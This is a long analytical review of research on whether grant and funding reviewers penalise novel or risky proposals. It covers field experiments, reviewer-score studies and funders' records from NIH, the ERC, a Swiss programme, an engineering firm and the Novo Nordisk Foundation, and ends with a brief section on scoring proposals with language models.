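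Boudreau and colleagues tried every combination of their controls and found that adding more generally made the novelty penalty larger. They regard this as evidence in their favour. If novel proposals scored badly because they were weaker in ways the researchers had not measured, as sceptics would suspect, controlling for signs of quality should make the penalty shrink.

They also argue that little is left for an unmeasured feature to explain. Their model with measured controls accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in scores. A model that gave each proposal its own adjustment, and so allowed for every difference between proposals, accounted for about 48 per cent. In the working paper, they added 27 measures of the proposal author's publication record to a model that already included the reviewer and the number of keywords. The novelty estimate changed only from −3.37 to −2.97.

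These arguments make it less likely that novelty was simply confused with poor quality, but the controls have weaknesses. Publications and citations describe an author's career, and a distinguished scientist can submit a poor six-page proposal. In the main regression, authors with more publications received lower scores when the other features were equal. The publication count may therefore be a poor measure of quality, or it may be too closely correlated with citations for the regression to separate their effects.

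The small number of proposals is a bigger problem. The 689 scores represent only about 49 proposals, at about 14 scores each, and perhaps ten of those proposals would be in the most novel fifth. With so few proposals and so many controls for topic and format, a regression can account for most of the differences between proposals even if the controls have little to do with quality. A proposal's 14 scores also all reflect the same idea and the same writing, so they are not independent tests of novelty. The published standard error of 0.64 is too small unless it fully allows for this.

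The working paper's estimate from all 150 proposals is somewhat reassuring because it does not depend on those 49. It was also negative and clearly distinguishable from zero, but it did not control for the author's record. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewers disliked very unusual combinations of topics, but much weaker evidence of how strongly they disliked them.

Even a perfectly measured penalty could be deserved, as Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge, and they had no record of how the projects turned out.

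### Self-interest, noise and feasibility

Boudreau and colleagues also used the scores to test several explanations for the penalty. If reviewers were protecting their own careers, they should have been hardest on novel proposals close to their own work, because those would threaten them most. The researchers found no sign of this. The novelty penalty did not detectably depend on the distance between a proposal and the reviewer's own work, and the effect of that distance did not vary with the reviewer's seniority or gender. Reviewers' reactions also did not change suddenly when a proposal was especially close to their own research.

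These tests are evidence against self-interest, but they do not rule it out. The test of whether distance changed the penalty gave an estimate of −0.38 with a standard error of 1.06, so it could have missed even a large effect in either direction. Hiding the applicants' names also removed many of the usual opportunities for favouritism. The working paper checked the 11 cases in which a reviewer had coauthored a paper with the applicant, and the 39 in which both worked at the same hospital or division. Neither connection detectably changed scores, though 11 cases are too few to detect much.

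Random error cannot explain a lower average score. It would also have made reviewers disagree more about novel proposals, but Boudreau and colleagues found that scores for the most novel fifth were no more spread out than scores for the rest. They reached the same result in the working paper by comparing the range and standard deviation of each proposal's scores.

A rule that relies on one enthusiastic reviewer would help novel proposals most if they divided reviewers, with a few admirers among many sceptics. In this competition, however, the scores for very novel proposals were lower as a group. The reviewers never met, so the low scores were their individual judgements, and replacing the panel with one randomly chosen member would not have removed the penalty. To avoid it, a funder would have needed to find a reviewer with unusual tastes.

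Novel ideas do divide opinion in some other settings. Wayne Johnson, who studied films and companies, told the University of Utah that opinions varied more widely about the more unconventional ones. Medical researchers share more training than film audiences do, which may be why they reacted to novelty more uniformly.

Doubts about feasibility explained a minority of the novelty penalty. Reviewers also scored each proposal's feasibility from 1 to 10. When Boudreau and colleagues added these scores to their model, the novelty estimate fell from −2.21 to −1.70, a reduction of 23 per cent. Even this share is uncertain, because the same person gave both scores and a reviewer who disliked an idea may have marked it down for feasibility as well.

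That left two main explanations for reviewers' behaviour. Boudreau and colleagues favour misreading. They accept that dislike of unknown odds could also play a part but note that it doesn't explain why reviewers were more generous about subjects they knew less well. They reached this conclusion by elimination, and the experiment did not record what, if anything, reviewers misunderstood.

The setting also limits how far the result applies. The reviewers saw short proposals for seed money, with little preliminary data and without the applicant's name or record. On an ordinary panel, a strong record might reassure reviewers about a strange idea, and discussion might win some of them over or harden their doubts, but the experiment could not test either possibility.

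### Later tests of distance and novelty

Other researchers have followed up on the distance result more than the novelty result. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, tested whether it held in ordinary reviewing. They analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications from 2009 to 2012. The reviewers knew who the applicants were and rated their own expertise. Those who claimed more expertise gave worse scores, with a difference of 0.84 points on a five-point scale between the least and most expert reviewers in the data.

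The agreement is encouraging because the methods were so different. But Gallo and colleagues did not measure novelty and could not assign reviewers at random, and nearly all of their reviewers knew the subject well. Unlike Boudreau and colleagues, they also found that scores varied more among the more expert reviewers.

An NIH study by the economist Danielle Li appears to show the opposite. According to Gallo and colleagues, it found that applicants were more likely to win funding if members of the review committee had cited their work. The two results may be compatible. A reviewer who has cited an applicant knows some of that person's past research, and this may count in the applicant's favour even if the reviewer sees more faults in the proposal. Boudreau's reviewers could not use such knowledge because they did not know who the applicants were.

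Evidence from astronomy is mixed. Some observatories now ask applicants for telescope time to review one another's proposals. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) reports a trial of this system in which experts were at most marginally harsher, with a sample about a sixth the size of Gallo's. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) found that reviewers for the ALMA radio telescope tended to give better-than-average rankings to proposals similar to their declared expertise. Specialists may therefore be harsher in biomedicine but not in every field.

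No study published by late 2026 appears to have repeated the novelty test with randomly assigned reviewers or reanalysed the original scores. The closest field experiment concerns risk. In *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, Bento (2025) registered a plan for 133 proposals with four reviewers each. Three reviewers use the funder's standard form. The fourth uses a new form and first lists the project's possible outcomes and estimates the value and probability of each, much as Stephan and Franzoni recommend. Because the fourth reviewer is always the last to join, a difference between the forms could partly reflect a difference between early and late recruits. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, contains no results.

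*Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2022) describes a study of peer review at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. The study, by contrast, found no bias against novel papers, and journals were likely to accept them. This is roughly what Gross and Bergstrom's model predicts, since journal reviewers can see the results that a funder's reviewers have to guess at. But the papers had already been through a selection that the proposals had not, because scientists had found the means to do the work and had chosen to submit it.

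## Experiments on how reviewers combine scores and treat risk

The reviewers in the medical school experiment worked alone. In most competitions, reviewers learn what their colleagues think, and someone then combines their scores into one decision. Either step could increase or reduce the novelty penalty. Researchers have run experiments on both steps, but they usually varied a proposal's risk or the scores of other reviewers rather than the proposal's novelty.

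### Risk in one reviewer's score

Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, tested how reviewers respond to risk when a project's novelty stays the same. They asked 605 experienced grant reviewers to imagine sitting on an NIH panel while a colleague summarised an application. Each reviewer read and scored two invented summaries of 300 to 400 words. One described no weaknesses. The other described the same importance and innovation but added an inexperienced lead scientist, a risky method or both. According to the researchers' conference abstract, *Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers' Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*, the risky method lacked pilot studies, and signs of toxicity in the first stage would have ruled out the later stages.

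Most reviewers scored the flawed summary worse than the flawless one. The share was 65 per cent when only the scientist was inexperienced, 79 per cent when only the method was risky and 88 per cent when the summary had both problems.

These results do not prove that reviewers are risk-averse. The flawed projects had the same promised benefits but a lower chance of success, so their expected value was lower and even a risk-neutral reviewer should have marked them down. To isolate risk aversion, the researchers would have had to raise the flawed projects' promised benefits until their expected value matched that of the other projects.

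The experiment's findings on innovation are more worrying for novel proposals. Reviewers scored each summary on innovation as well as overall, and the median innovation score was the same in every version. For the flawless summary, each point worse on innovation multiplied the odds of a worse overall score by 2.24, other criteria being equal. The multiplier was about 0.85 when the method was risky, which is close to no effect, and about 1.2 in the other two versions. Reviewers recognised the innovation but gave it little or no credit once they had seen a flaw. This may hurt novel projects more than routine ones, because novel projects are less likely to have pilot studies.

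Scores also varied more for the riskier summaries, as theories of risk and ambiguity predict. Some of the difference may be an artefact, since most reviewers scored the flawless summary near the top of the scale, where there is little room to disagree. Boudreau and colleagues had found that scores varied no more for highly novel proposals than for others, so reviewers may disagree about risk but largely agree in disliking unusual topics.

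Gallo and Schmaling also gave the reviewers a personality questionnaire on openness to experience, as a rough measure of their tolerance for risk. Openness did not predict their overall scores. Choosing reviewers by temperament may therefore do little to help risky proposals, although a questionnaire about research risk might have predicted scores better.

### The weights reviewers give to separate criteria

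At the time of these experiments, NIH reviewers scored an application on five criteria and then gave it an overall score. NIH told them that the overall score should not simply add up the others, so each reviewer had to decide how much each criterion mattered. According to Wang, a 2026 study by Franzoni and colleagues found that panels weight criteria implicitly and unevenly when they combine separate scores into one judgement.

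Uneven weights can produce a novelty penalty even if reviewers like novelty. Suppose a reviewer uses NIH's scale, on which lower scores are better, and gives a routine project 2 for methods and 4 for innovation, and a novel project 4 for methods and 2 for innovation. With equal weights, both projects average 3. If methods count twice as much as innovation, the routine project gets 2.7 and the novel one 3.3.

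NIH reviewers seem to give the most weight to methods. Gallo, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Risk evaluation in peer review of grant applications*, cite an analysis of NIH proposals in which the score for approach tracked the overall score most closely, followed by significance and innovation. However, reviewers may adjust their scores on the criteria to fit an overall impression, which weakens this evidence. In Gallo and Schmaling's experiment, reviewers gave the research environment worse scores in the flawed summaries, even though its description had not changed.

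The 2018 article also reports a survey comparing how reviewers and applicants describe the process. The researchers emailed 13,091 scientists, and 9.4 per cent responded. Of the respondents who had recently served on a panel, 81 per cent said they considered innovation when choosing the best science, and 58 per cent said the risks of innovative research affected their scores. But only 24 per cent of applicants said their latest feedback had addressed innovation, and 27 per cent said it had commented on risk.

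Gallo and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers are biased against risk without knowing it. The survey cannot establish this, because the two groups were describing different proposals and answering different questions. The question for applicants was where their feedback had "primarily" focused, so they may have left out minor comments. Only 53 per cent mentioned methodology, which almost every critique should cover. Funded applicants were also no more likely than unfunded ones to recall comments on innovation.

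Fifty-seven per cent of reviewers said an applicant's track record made them more lenient about weaknesses in the methods. Reviewers may therefore penalize an unusual idea less when it comes from a well-known scientist than when it comes from a newcomer.

### Seeing other reviewers' scores

Reviewers who learn that their colleagues disagree with them often change their scores. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they change them more after seeing lower scores than after seeing higher ones. The study used two competitions run by a US medical school. The 2017 competition asked for three-page ideas for applying computation to health problems and gave prizes of up to $1,000. The 2018 competition offered grants of up to $50,000 for research on the microbiome, the microbes that live in the human body. In total, 369 evaluators produced 761 evaluations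 of 97 proposals.

Evaluators scored each proposal without knowing who had written it, on scales where higher was better. Almost all of them then saw a range of scores, such as 2 to 5, that the researchers had invented but presented as coming from other reviewers. In 2017 the range was always above or below the evaluator's own score, while in 2018 it was low, middling or high regardless of that score. The evaluators could then revise their scores.

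Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, compared with evaluators whose scores fell inside the range they saw. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45 points. On these figures, lower scores had about 70 per cent more influence than higher ones.

Some of the asymmetry may be due to who saw which scores. Evaluators who had given the top score could not see a higher one, and those who had given the bottom score could not see a lower one. If harsh scorers are simply more stubborn than generous ones, criticism will appear to have more influence than praise. Lane and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the middle scores, where evaluators could see either. The revisions were then 0.63 points down and 0.56 points up, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap widened to 0.66 against 0.50 when they compared evaluators who had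 given the same original score, and to 0.91 against 0.51 when they also allowed for each evaluator's general tendency to revise. The standard errors were too large to establish even this last gap. The experiments are strong evidence that reviewers follow their colleagues, but weaker evidence that they follow criticism more than praise.

The evaluators' written comments help explain the asymmetry. In the 2018 competition, the researchers asked evaluators why they had or had not changed their scores, and analysed 286 of the answers. About 85 per cent of the comments written after seeing lower scores were about the proposal itself, such as its impact, methods or feasibility, compared with 74 per cent after higher scores and 62 per cent after similar ones. One evaluator who had given a 5 saw scores of 1 to 3, cut the score to 3 and explained that the applicants had not controlled for a confounding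 factor. Another who had given a 2 saw scores of 4 to 6 and wrote only, "My score is not influenced by other reviewers' evaluation."

Lane and colleagues conclude that low scores made evaluators look harder for weaknesses. But the evaluators wrote their comments after seeing the scores, so they may have been defending a score change they had already decided to make. They also responded about equally to specialists in their own field and experts from another field, which suggests that they did not treat criticism as a sign of greater expertise.

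The effect is an average over all proposals. Lane and colleagues called the projects novel, but did not measure their risk or test whether revisions differed between more and less novel ones. Their argument that sharing scores makes funding more conservative assumes that risky proposals have more visible weaknesses.

Taken at face value, the revisions imply a small penalty for any proposal that divides its reviewers. If half the reviewers see scores lower than their own and the other half see higher ones, their revisions partly cancel, and the average falls by about 0.15 points. A proposal that all reviewers agree on loses almost nothing. Sharing scores would therefore hurt novel proposals more than others only if novel proposals caused more disagreement, and the evidence so far suggests that they do not. The result from Boudreau and colleagues supports this, and Wang notes that in the study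 of 49 journals, reviewers disagreed about equally over papers at all levels of novelty.

Small revisions can still change who wins. Lane and colleagues picked out the 160 evaluations in which the invented range happened to contain the real average of the other reviewers' scores. Evaluators lowered their scores in 25 per cent of these cases and raised them in 9 per cent. Re-ranking the proposals with the revised scores changed 40 per cent of the winners in each competition. This probably overstates the effect, because the ranking used only about two evaluations per proposal, while the competitions had collected seven to nine.

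Members of real panels also discuss their reasons, which the experiments left out. Wang summarises several studies of these discussions. In one, covering a large set of panels, discussion moved about one application in ten across a notional funding line, more often down than up. In another, two panels scored the same 65 proposals, and their verdicts were no closer after discussion than if each panel had averaged its members' earlier scores. A third found that discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them, so an application's result may depend more on which panel reviews it. As Wang describes them, none of the three studies looked at novel proposals separately.

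### What scientists would do with disagreement

Richard Carson, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jeffrey Shrader tested whether scientists would simply average reviewers' scores, as most funding agencies do. For the main experiment in *Choose Your Moments*, they recruited 313 biomedical researchers who had recently held NIH grants. In each of four rounds, participants saw the titles of four real NIH projects, with abstracts they could open. Each project came with 30 invented reviewer scores and a summary of their average and spread. Participants then ranked the four projects in the order they would fund them.

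The researchers assigned the scores at random, so projects with divided reviews were no better or worse than the others. They measured disagreement by the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The participants cared most about the average, but among projects with the same average they preferred the one with more disagreement. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower in return for one extra unit of variance. If higher scores are better, they ranked projects roughly by

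average score + 0.1 × variance.

For example, two of the projects had an average score of 6.3, but the variance was 3.3 for one and 9.5 for the other. A funder ranking projects by average score would place both near the middle. Ranking them by the participants' preferences would move the lower-variance project down to the 44th percentile and the higher-variance one up to the 63rd.

The preference was modest, about a tenth as strong as the preference for a higher average. It did not depend on ignoring bad reviews, since replacing a middling score with the worst possible one reduced a project's chances about as much as replacing it with the best possible one improved them. Lane and colleagues did report an asymmetry, but their evaluators were deciding whether to change their own scores, while Carson and colleagues' participants were judging other people's scores and had no earlier opinion to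 defend.

Participants whose own research was close to a project were more tolerant of disagreement about it, and those furthest away gave it almost no weight. Boudreau and colleagues found that specialists gave lower scores than outsiders, so specialists may score strictly but still be willing to fund a project that divides other reviewers. A funder could therefore keep specialists involved in the final choice.

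A second experiment, with 250 other researchers, tested whether tight budgets make scientists more cautious. Participants chose four projects out of ten and then had to give one up. The project they dropped tended to have a lower average score and more disagreement among reviewers than the three they kept. When they could add a fifth project instead, they showed no preference for projects that divided reviewers. A larger budget might therefore save some divisive projects from being cut without encouraging scientists to look for more of them.

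*Choose Your Moments* does not show that funding divisive projects would lead to better science, because the money was imaginary and nobody carried out the projects. The researchers also showed participants the spread of scores beside the average, which may have prompted them to use it. Since the scores were random, the results concern a preference for projects that reviewers disagree about, and they apply to novelty only if novel projects divide reviewers.

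The experiment also provides little support for the golden ticket. Participants showed no clear preference for or against projects whose scores split into two opposing camps, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. The researchers interpret their results as a preference for projects with healthy disagreement among reviewers, but not for those with a single enthusiastic supporter.

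### How an average can act as a veto

When a funding line is strict, averaging scores gives a harsh reviewer more power than an enthusiastic one. Suppose three reviewers use NIH's scale, on which 1 is best, and the funder requires an average of 2.0 or better. If two reviewers give an application a 1 and the third gives it a 5, the average is 2.3 and the application is rejected. The two enthusiastic reviewers cannot offset the 5 because they have already given the best possible score. If the line were 5.0, the application would be funded despite the third reviewer's score.

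This happens without any bias in the reviewers or in the arithmetic, and it gets worse as funding becomes scarcer. It may help explain a result from an earlier study by Jerrim and de Vries, which *Choose Your Moments* cites. A single negative review reduced a proposal's chance of funding from about 55 per cent to about 25 per cent, even when its other reviews were good.

The scientists' own rule would slightly weaken the veto. Scores of 1, 1 and 5 have a variance of 3.6, so the application would gain 0.36 points and just clear the funding line, if the funder didn't move it. With scores of 1, 1 and 6, it would still fail. Carson and colleagues applied the rule to four sets of review scores, including those from the competitions that Lane and colleagues studied. It would have replaced between 4 and 6 per cent of funded projects, or about 10 per cent with the stronger preferences of scientists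 close to the subject.

A simpler version of the rule would use disagreement only to break ties. In one simulation of NIH review, five applications near the top of the ranking had the same average score. Boudreau (2026) argues in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that peer review is better at filtering out poor submissions than at ranking acceptable ones. If so, breaking ties this way would sacrifice little.

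### Scoring by AI

Language models can now score proposals, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether they treat novelty differently from human reviewers. Researchers could test this fairly simply by having models and people score the same proposals, then comparing how quickly each group's scores fall as the share of new keyword pairs rises.

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that experts disagree about proposals and that nobody can reliably predict which research will succeed, so there is no agreed set of correct scores for checking a model. A model built to match reviewers' past scores will tend to reproduce any novelty penalty in them. A model that agreed less with reviewers might be correcting their bias or making new mistakes, and the scores alone would not show which.

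Using the same model for every application would also bring back the problem of correlated readers, because three runs of one model will probably share most of their doubts about an unusual idea. A funder that replaced a mixed panel with one model could lose some of the disagreement that participants in Carson and colleagues' study valued.

### Where the penalty arises

Most of the measured penalty for novelty comes from individual reviewers. In the medical school experiment, it appeared even though no reviewer had seen a colleague's score. Gallo and Schmaling's reviewers also worked alone, and they largely stopped rewarding innovation once they saw a flaw. Based on the figures from Lane and colleagues, sharing scores lowers a divisive proposal's score by about 0.15 points, but there is no comparable evidence linking discussion to novelty, and no experiment has compared the scores of novel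 and conventional proposals before and after reviewers confer.

Averaging reviewers' scores ignores disagreement and, when the funding line is strict, lets one critic outweigh several supporters. This hurts proposals that divide reviewers, and Gallo and Schmaling's evidence suggests that these are more likely to be risky proposals than novel ones. Averaging makes little difference to a proposal that every reviewer scores low, as happened with the most novel ideas at the medical school.

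Changing the decision rule can therefore correct only part of the problem. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar point about golden tickets and lotteries, which add individual discretion or chance to the funding decision but leave reviewing largely unchanged. To get reviewers to give more credit for novelty, a funder would have to change what it asks them to score or choose different reviewers.

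## What funders' own records show

Experiments on reviewers usually involve small prizes or imaginary money. Funders' records, some covering decades, show what happened when large grants and whole careers depended on the decision. But funders didn't assign reviewers at random, and most let outsiders see only the winners. Depending on what was available, researchers have measured novelty in the proposal, the applicant's earlier papers or the papers that came out of the grant, and many of the differences between their results come from that choice.

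### Risk and renewal at NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied by far the largest set of grants, using data on NIH's standard research grant, the R01, from 1980 to 2015. When an R01 ends, its holder can compete to renew it for another cycle. The data cover 103,164 cycles and 37,222 scientists, and NIH renewed 45 per cent of the cycles. The data exclude rejected first applications. They also lack the texts of the renewal applications, so Azoulay and Greenblatt inferred a project's risk from the papers that the grant had already produced.

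They used four measures, and compared scientists with similar careers, earlier funding and institutions whose grants had gone through the same NIH institute and review panel. The table shows how far renewal rates in the safest and riskiest tenths differed from the rate for the grants in between, in percentage points. (For disruptiveness, the tenths refer to all papers in PubMed that year.)

| Measure of risk | What it records | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Gap |
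|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Distance between the grant's most and least cited papers | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruptiveness | Whether later work cites the grant's top paper without citing that paper's own sources | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | Share of keyword pairs new to the scientist in the past five years | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out | Share of keyword pairs that no other grant holder on the same panel uses | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

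On every measure, more than half of the gap comes from the high renewal rate of the safest grants. For disruptiveness, the share is four fifths, and the most disruptive grants were renewed more often than the next most disruptive. Besides penalizing risk, NIH reviewers therefore seem to have rewarded caution.

Reviewers of a renewal can see what the first cycle achieved, so they may have been reacting to disappointing results rather than to risk. This objection applies most to the measure of extreme outcomes, since a grant scores high on it only if at least one of its papers went almost uncited. But the measure should also understate any penalty for risk, because grants with many papers tend to have a wider spread between their best and worst papers and are more likely to be renewed. When Azoulay and Greenblatt controlled for the number and quality of papers, some of the gaps shrank but none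 of the overall patterns disappeared.

Azoulay and Greenblatt tested whether the penalty for pivoting might arise because reviewers object when a scientist wins money for one project and then does another. They separated grants whose original abstract had announced a change of direction from those whose abstract had not. The penalty was about the same in both groups, so scientists were penalized later even when the panel had approved the pivot.

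Scientists who never applied for renewal also appear in the data as having failed to get it. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that most grant holders apply, and that being deterred by the odds is much like being rejected by the panel. This is reasonable for discouraged scientists, but a scientist whose work has moved to a new subject may prefer to submit a new application instead. That choice would look like a penalty for pivoting even if the new application succeeded.

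Azoulay and Greenblatt regard their estimates as a lower bound on the penalty, because the riskiest proposals presumably never won a first grant. This assumes that first-round reviewers also dislike risk, which a sample of grant winners cannot show. Azoulay and Greenblatt also describe their results as associations, not proof of cause.

In a later revision of the paper, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk as a scientist's choice to commit effort to a project whose outcomes are more widely spread or less well understood than those of the alternatives. Pivoting and standing out fit this definition fairly well, but citations and disruptiveness fit it less well because nobody knows them until years after the choice.

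### How novelty can pay when risk does not

The same study found that novelty was associated with higher renewal rates. The increase was about as large as the penalty for risk, which hardly changed after controlling for novelty. Citing Azoulay and Greenblatt as evidence that NIH penalises novel research reverses their finding.

Their measure of novelty helps explain this. A pair of keywords counts as new for three years after it first appears in PubMed, and about 8 per cent of the pairs in the sample qualified. A laboratory that quickly adopts someone else's new technique will score as novel. In the medical school experiment, by contrast, a pair counted only if no paper had ever used it. Azoulay and Greenblatt obtained similar results when they cut the three years to one, but even then a scientist could score well by joining a trend early. They suggest that a cautious funder with a duty to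 support new ideas may favour "safe" novelty, meaning projects that look innovative but are unlikely to fail.

They also found that the penalty for risk was steeper among more novel projects. This is compatible with novel projects having a higher renewal rate overall, since a higher rate can still fall faster as risk increases. Suppose NIH renewed 45 per cent of safe conventional grants and 40 per cent of risky conventional ones, compared with 55 per cent of safe novel grants and 43 per cent of risky novel ones. Novel grants would do better at either level of risk, but risk would lower their renewal rate by 12 points, compared with 5 points for conventional grants.

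The evidence that novel projects face a steeper penalty for risk is mixed. The 2025 paper finds a steeper penalty for pivoting and standing out, but on the other two measures the difference between novel and conventional projects could easily be due to chance. The revision reports only that the penalty "tends to be sharper" for more novel research. It states more firmly that new investigators were penalized more for risk than established ones.

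Azoulay and Greenblatt think these patterns show that the penalty is excessive. They argue that a funder learns more from an experiment when little is known about the field or the scientist, and should tolerate more risk in those cases. They add that riskier grants, once renewed, tended to earn more citations in patents. But reviewers could reply that a scientist who moves into a new area might fail either because the area is unproven or because they lack experience in it. Franzoni and Veugelers cite work by Hill and colleagues which found that the impact of research falls steeply as scientists move away from their previous work. If so, reviewers might be partly right to mark down pivots into novel areas more heavily.

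### Two programmes that asked for bold research

The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's main funder of basic research, began in 2007 with an explicit mission to support "high-risk/high-gain" work. For *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) obtained records of 10,036 applications made from 2007 to 2013. These included every funded application and, for most years, random samples of the rejected ones, which they weighted to represent the whole competition. They checked whether at least one of each applicant's papers from the previous five years was in the most novel 1 per cent of its field, as they did not have the proposals or the scores. A paper counted as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and as more novel if the two journals were normally far apart.

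About 14 per cent of applicants had a very novel paper. Their raw success rate was close to everyone else's, but they were less likely to win than applicants with similar publication counts, fields, countries and citation records. The raw rates probably don't show this penalty because prolific scientists have more chances to produce a very novel paper and are also more likely to win grants. The medical school experiment also found a small raw difference and a clear penalty after controls.

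The ERC favoured applicants with a highly cited paper, but less so if they also had a highly novel one. Veugelers and colleagues report their results as coefficients in a probability model, which can be converted into chances of success for an applicant who would otherwise have a 10 per cent chance, roughly the ERC average. A highly novel paper without a highly cited one lowers that chance to about 7 per cent. A highly cited paper without a highly novel one raises it to about 20 per cent, and having both raises it to about 15 per cent.

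The penalty was larger for early-career applicants. *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025) reports that it was also concentrated outside the top institutions. Franzoni and Veugelers say that juniors at leading universities did not face the penalty, and suggest that panels trust a novel approach more when it comes from an institution they respect. Reviewers in Gallo and colleagues' study similarly said that track records made them lenient.

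Overload is a possible cause. In the first stage, an ERC panel judged 100 to 200 applications, each from a short proposal and a CV. Science Business' *Funder has not lived up to its aim to back “high risk”* reports the study's view that overwhelmed panels took short cuts. Journal prestige and early citations are convenient short cuts, but they disadvantage novel work, which tends to appear in less prestigious journals and gain citations slowly. Veugelers and colleagues therefore expected the first stage to be harsher on novelty than the second, in which outside experts read the full proposal. The two stages were about equally harsh, so hurried reading of CVs cannot be the whole explanation.

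Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, studied SINERGIA, a Swiss National Science Foundation programme with similar aims that gives teams of established scientists large grants for breakthrough research. The data cover all 255 applications from 2008 to 2012, of which 114 won funding. A scientist counted as novel if one of their papers from the previous three years had cited a new pairing of journals, and at least 20 later papers had cited the same pairing.

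With other features equal, a team led by a novel scientist received a grade 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale, and its chance of funding was 31 percentage points lower. That is a large gap for a programme that funded 45 per cent of its applicants, but it is estimated from only about 35 applications with novel leaders. Roughly 10 of these (29 per cent) were funded, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. The raw gap is therefore about 18 points, and the controls account for the other 13 or so. With so few applications, the exact size of either gap is unreliable.

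The SINERGIA measure counts only new combinations that other researchers have taken up, which excludes those that were merely odd. The committee was therefore marking down scientists whose recent novel work had proved useful to others, or soon would, although this does not show that their next projects deserved funding.

Having a few novel scientists on a team did not lower its grade. The clear penalty was for teams in which they made up more than two thirds of the members. On average, novel scientists made up 24 per cent of the members of teams that received the lowest grade and 22 per cent in teams that received the highest, compared with 11 to 13 per cent in grades 3 to 5. Novel teams may therefore have produced both the best and the worst proposals, as judged by the committee. However, only 22 applications received the top grade, and a wide range of grades across proposals does not mean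 that reviewers disagreed about any one of them.

Both studies measure the novelty of scientists' papers, not of their proposals. A scientist who publishes unusual papers may submit a routine project, particularly if they think the panel wants one. In the NIH data, only about 40 per cent of the papers scientists published during a grant credited that grant, so a publication list is a rough guide to any single project.

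### A little novelty, but not too much

Companies also choose among research proposals, and sometimes they keep better records than public funders. *Evaluating novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) examines all 556 research and development applications that employees of a large engineering consultancy submitted between 2006 and 2008. The company fully funded 43 per cent, gave nothing to about 22 per cent and partly funded the rest. The study drew 574 keywords from employees' descriptions of their own expertise, and measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that appeared in none of those descriptions. A proposal could therefore count as novel if its idea was new to the firm but familiar elsewhere.

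Funding rose with novelty until about 26 per cent of the pairs were new, then fell. About 39 per cent of proposals were past this peak. On the fitted curve, a proposal at the 90th percentile of novelty still did about as well as one at the 25th, and a proposal with no new pairs did worse than either. The curve resembles the one from the medical school experiment.

A company has good reasons to turn down ideas that are new to it. One panel member told Criscuolo and colleagues about feeling more negative toward "things that are too far from what we do", because the firm might never use them. That reason applies less to a public science agency. Criscuolo and colleagues had no record of what the projects achieved, so they could not tell whether the panels' choices were good for the firm.

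Similar evidence for NIH comes from published papers. In *Does the NIH Fund Edge Science?*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2018) measured each paper's novelty by how recently the ideas it builds on had entered the literature, and checked whether NIH had supported the work. The analysis covers more than 24 million articles, according to ASAHP's *NIH Funding and the Pursuit of Edge Science*. The published version, *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science* (2020), found that NIH supported novel work more often than less novel work, but that papers using very recent ideas had NIH money less often than papers whose ideas had been around for a while. Franzoni and Veugelers put the age of the ideas NIH favoured at seven to ten years.

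A scientist who reads about a new idea has to write an application, wait for the decision and do the work, so few papers on a one-year-old idea could come from a grant awarded to pursue it. But Packalen and Bhattacharya found that NIH's support for the newest ideas declined over several decades, which this delay cannot easily explain.

NIH's preference for basic science over clinical research can also explain its apparent preference for novelty, because basic science uses newer ideas. SIEPR's *Encouraging Edge Science through NIH Funding Practices* points out that the preference for novelty would have disappeared if NIH had funded both kinds of research at equal rates. Azoulay and Greenblatt's result is less open to this explanation because they compared grants reviewed by the same panel.

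Packalen and Bhattacharya did not observe grant applications. If few NIH-funded papers use a new idea, the agency may have rejected proposals to study it, or scientists may not have submitted any.

### Individual scores and panel decisions

The engineering company's records also show how panels affect the result. Panels had an average of 44 proposals of all kinds to consider, and as many as 118. When a panel had more proposals, its preference shifted towards less novel projects. In one panel for which Criscuolo and colleagues knew the order of discussion, novel projects did worse when they came up later in the meeting. Panels whose members had more varied expertise were more willing to fund novelty. Having a colleague from the same office on the panel helped ordinary proposals but did little for very novel ones, contrary to what the researchers had predicted.

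These are promising things for a funder to change, since it is easier to shorten an agenda than to alter reviewers' tastes. But nobody assigned the workloads or panels at random, so busy meetings may have differed in other ways. The researchers controlled for one possible difference, the remaining budget.

The most direct comparison of scores and decisions comes from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a 2026 study by Feliciani, Christensen, Walsh and Franzoni that covers ten years of the foundation's proposals, including rejected ones, and measures novelty from keywords in the proposals. Reviewers scored each proposal independently, then a panel met to recommend winners. Novel and conventional proposals received similar average scores, but after the panel meetings novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win than conventional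 ones with the same score and budget in the same call. The average funding rate was 21.4 per cent, so novel proposals' chances were 7 to 9 per cent lower in relative terms.

This conflicts with the medical school experiment, in which reviewers marked novelty down without meeting. The Danish panels saw the reviewers' scores and still chose differently. The study shows when the penalty appeared but not why. The panels may have feared blame, put more weight on feasibility when they had to defend a choice aloud, or known something about the proposals that the scores left out. The effect also appears much smaller than in the Swiss data. Of 1,000 novel proposals, 15 to 20 would have missed out on a grant because of the panels' preference.

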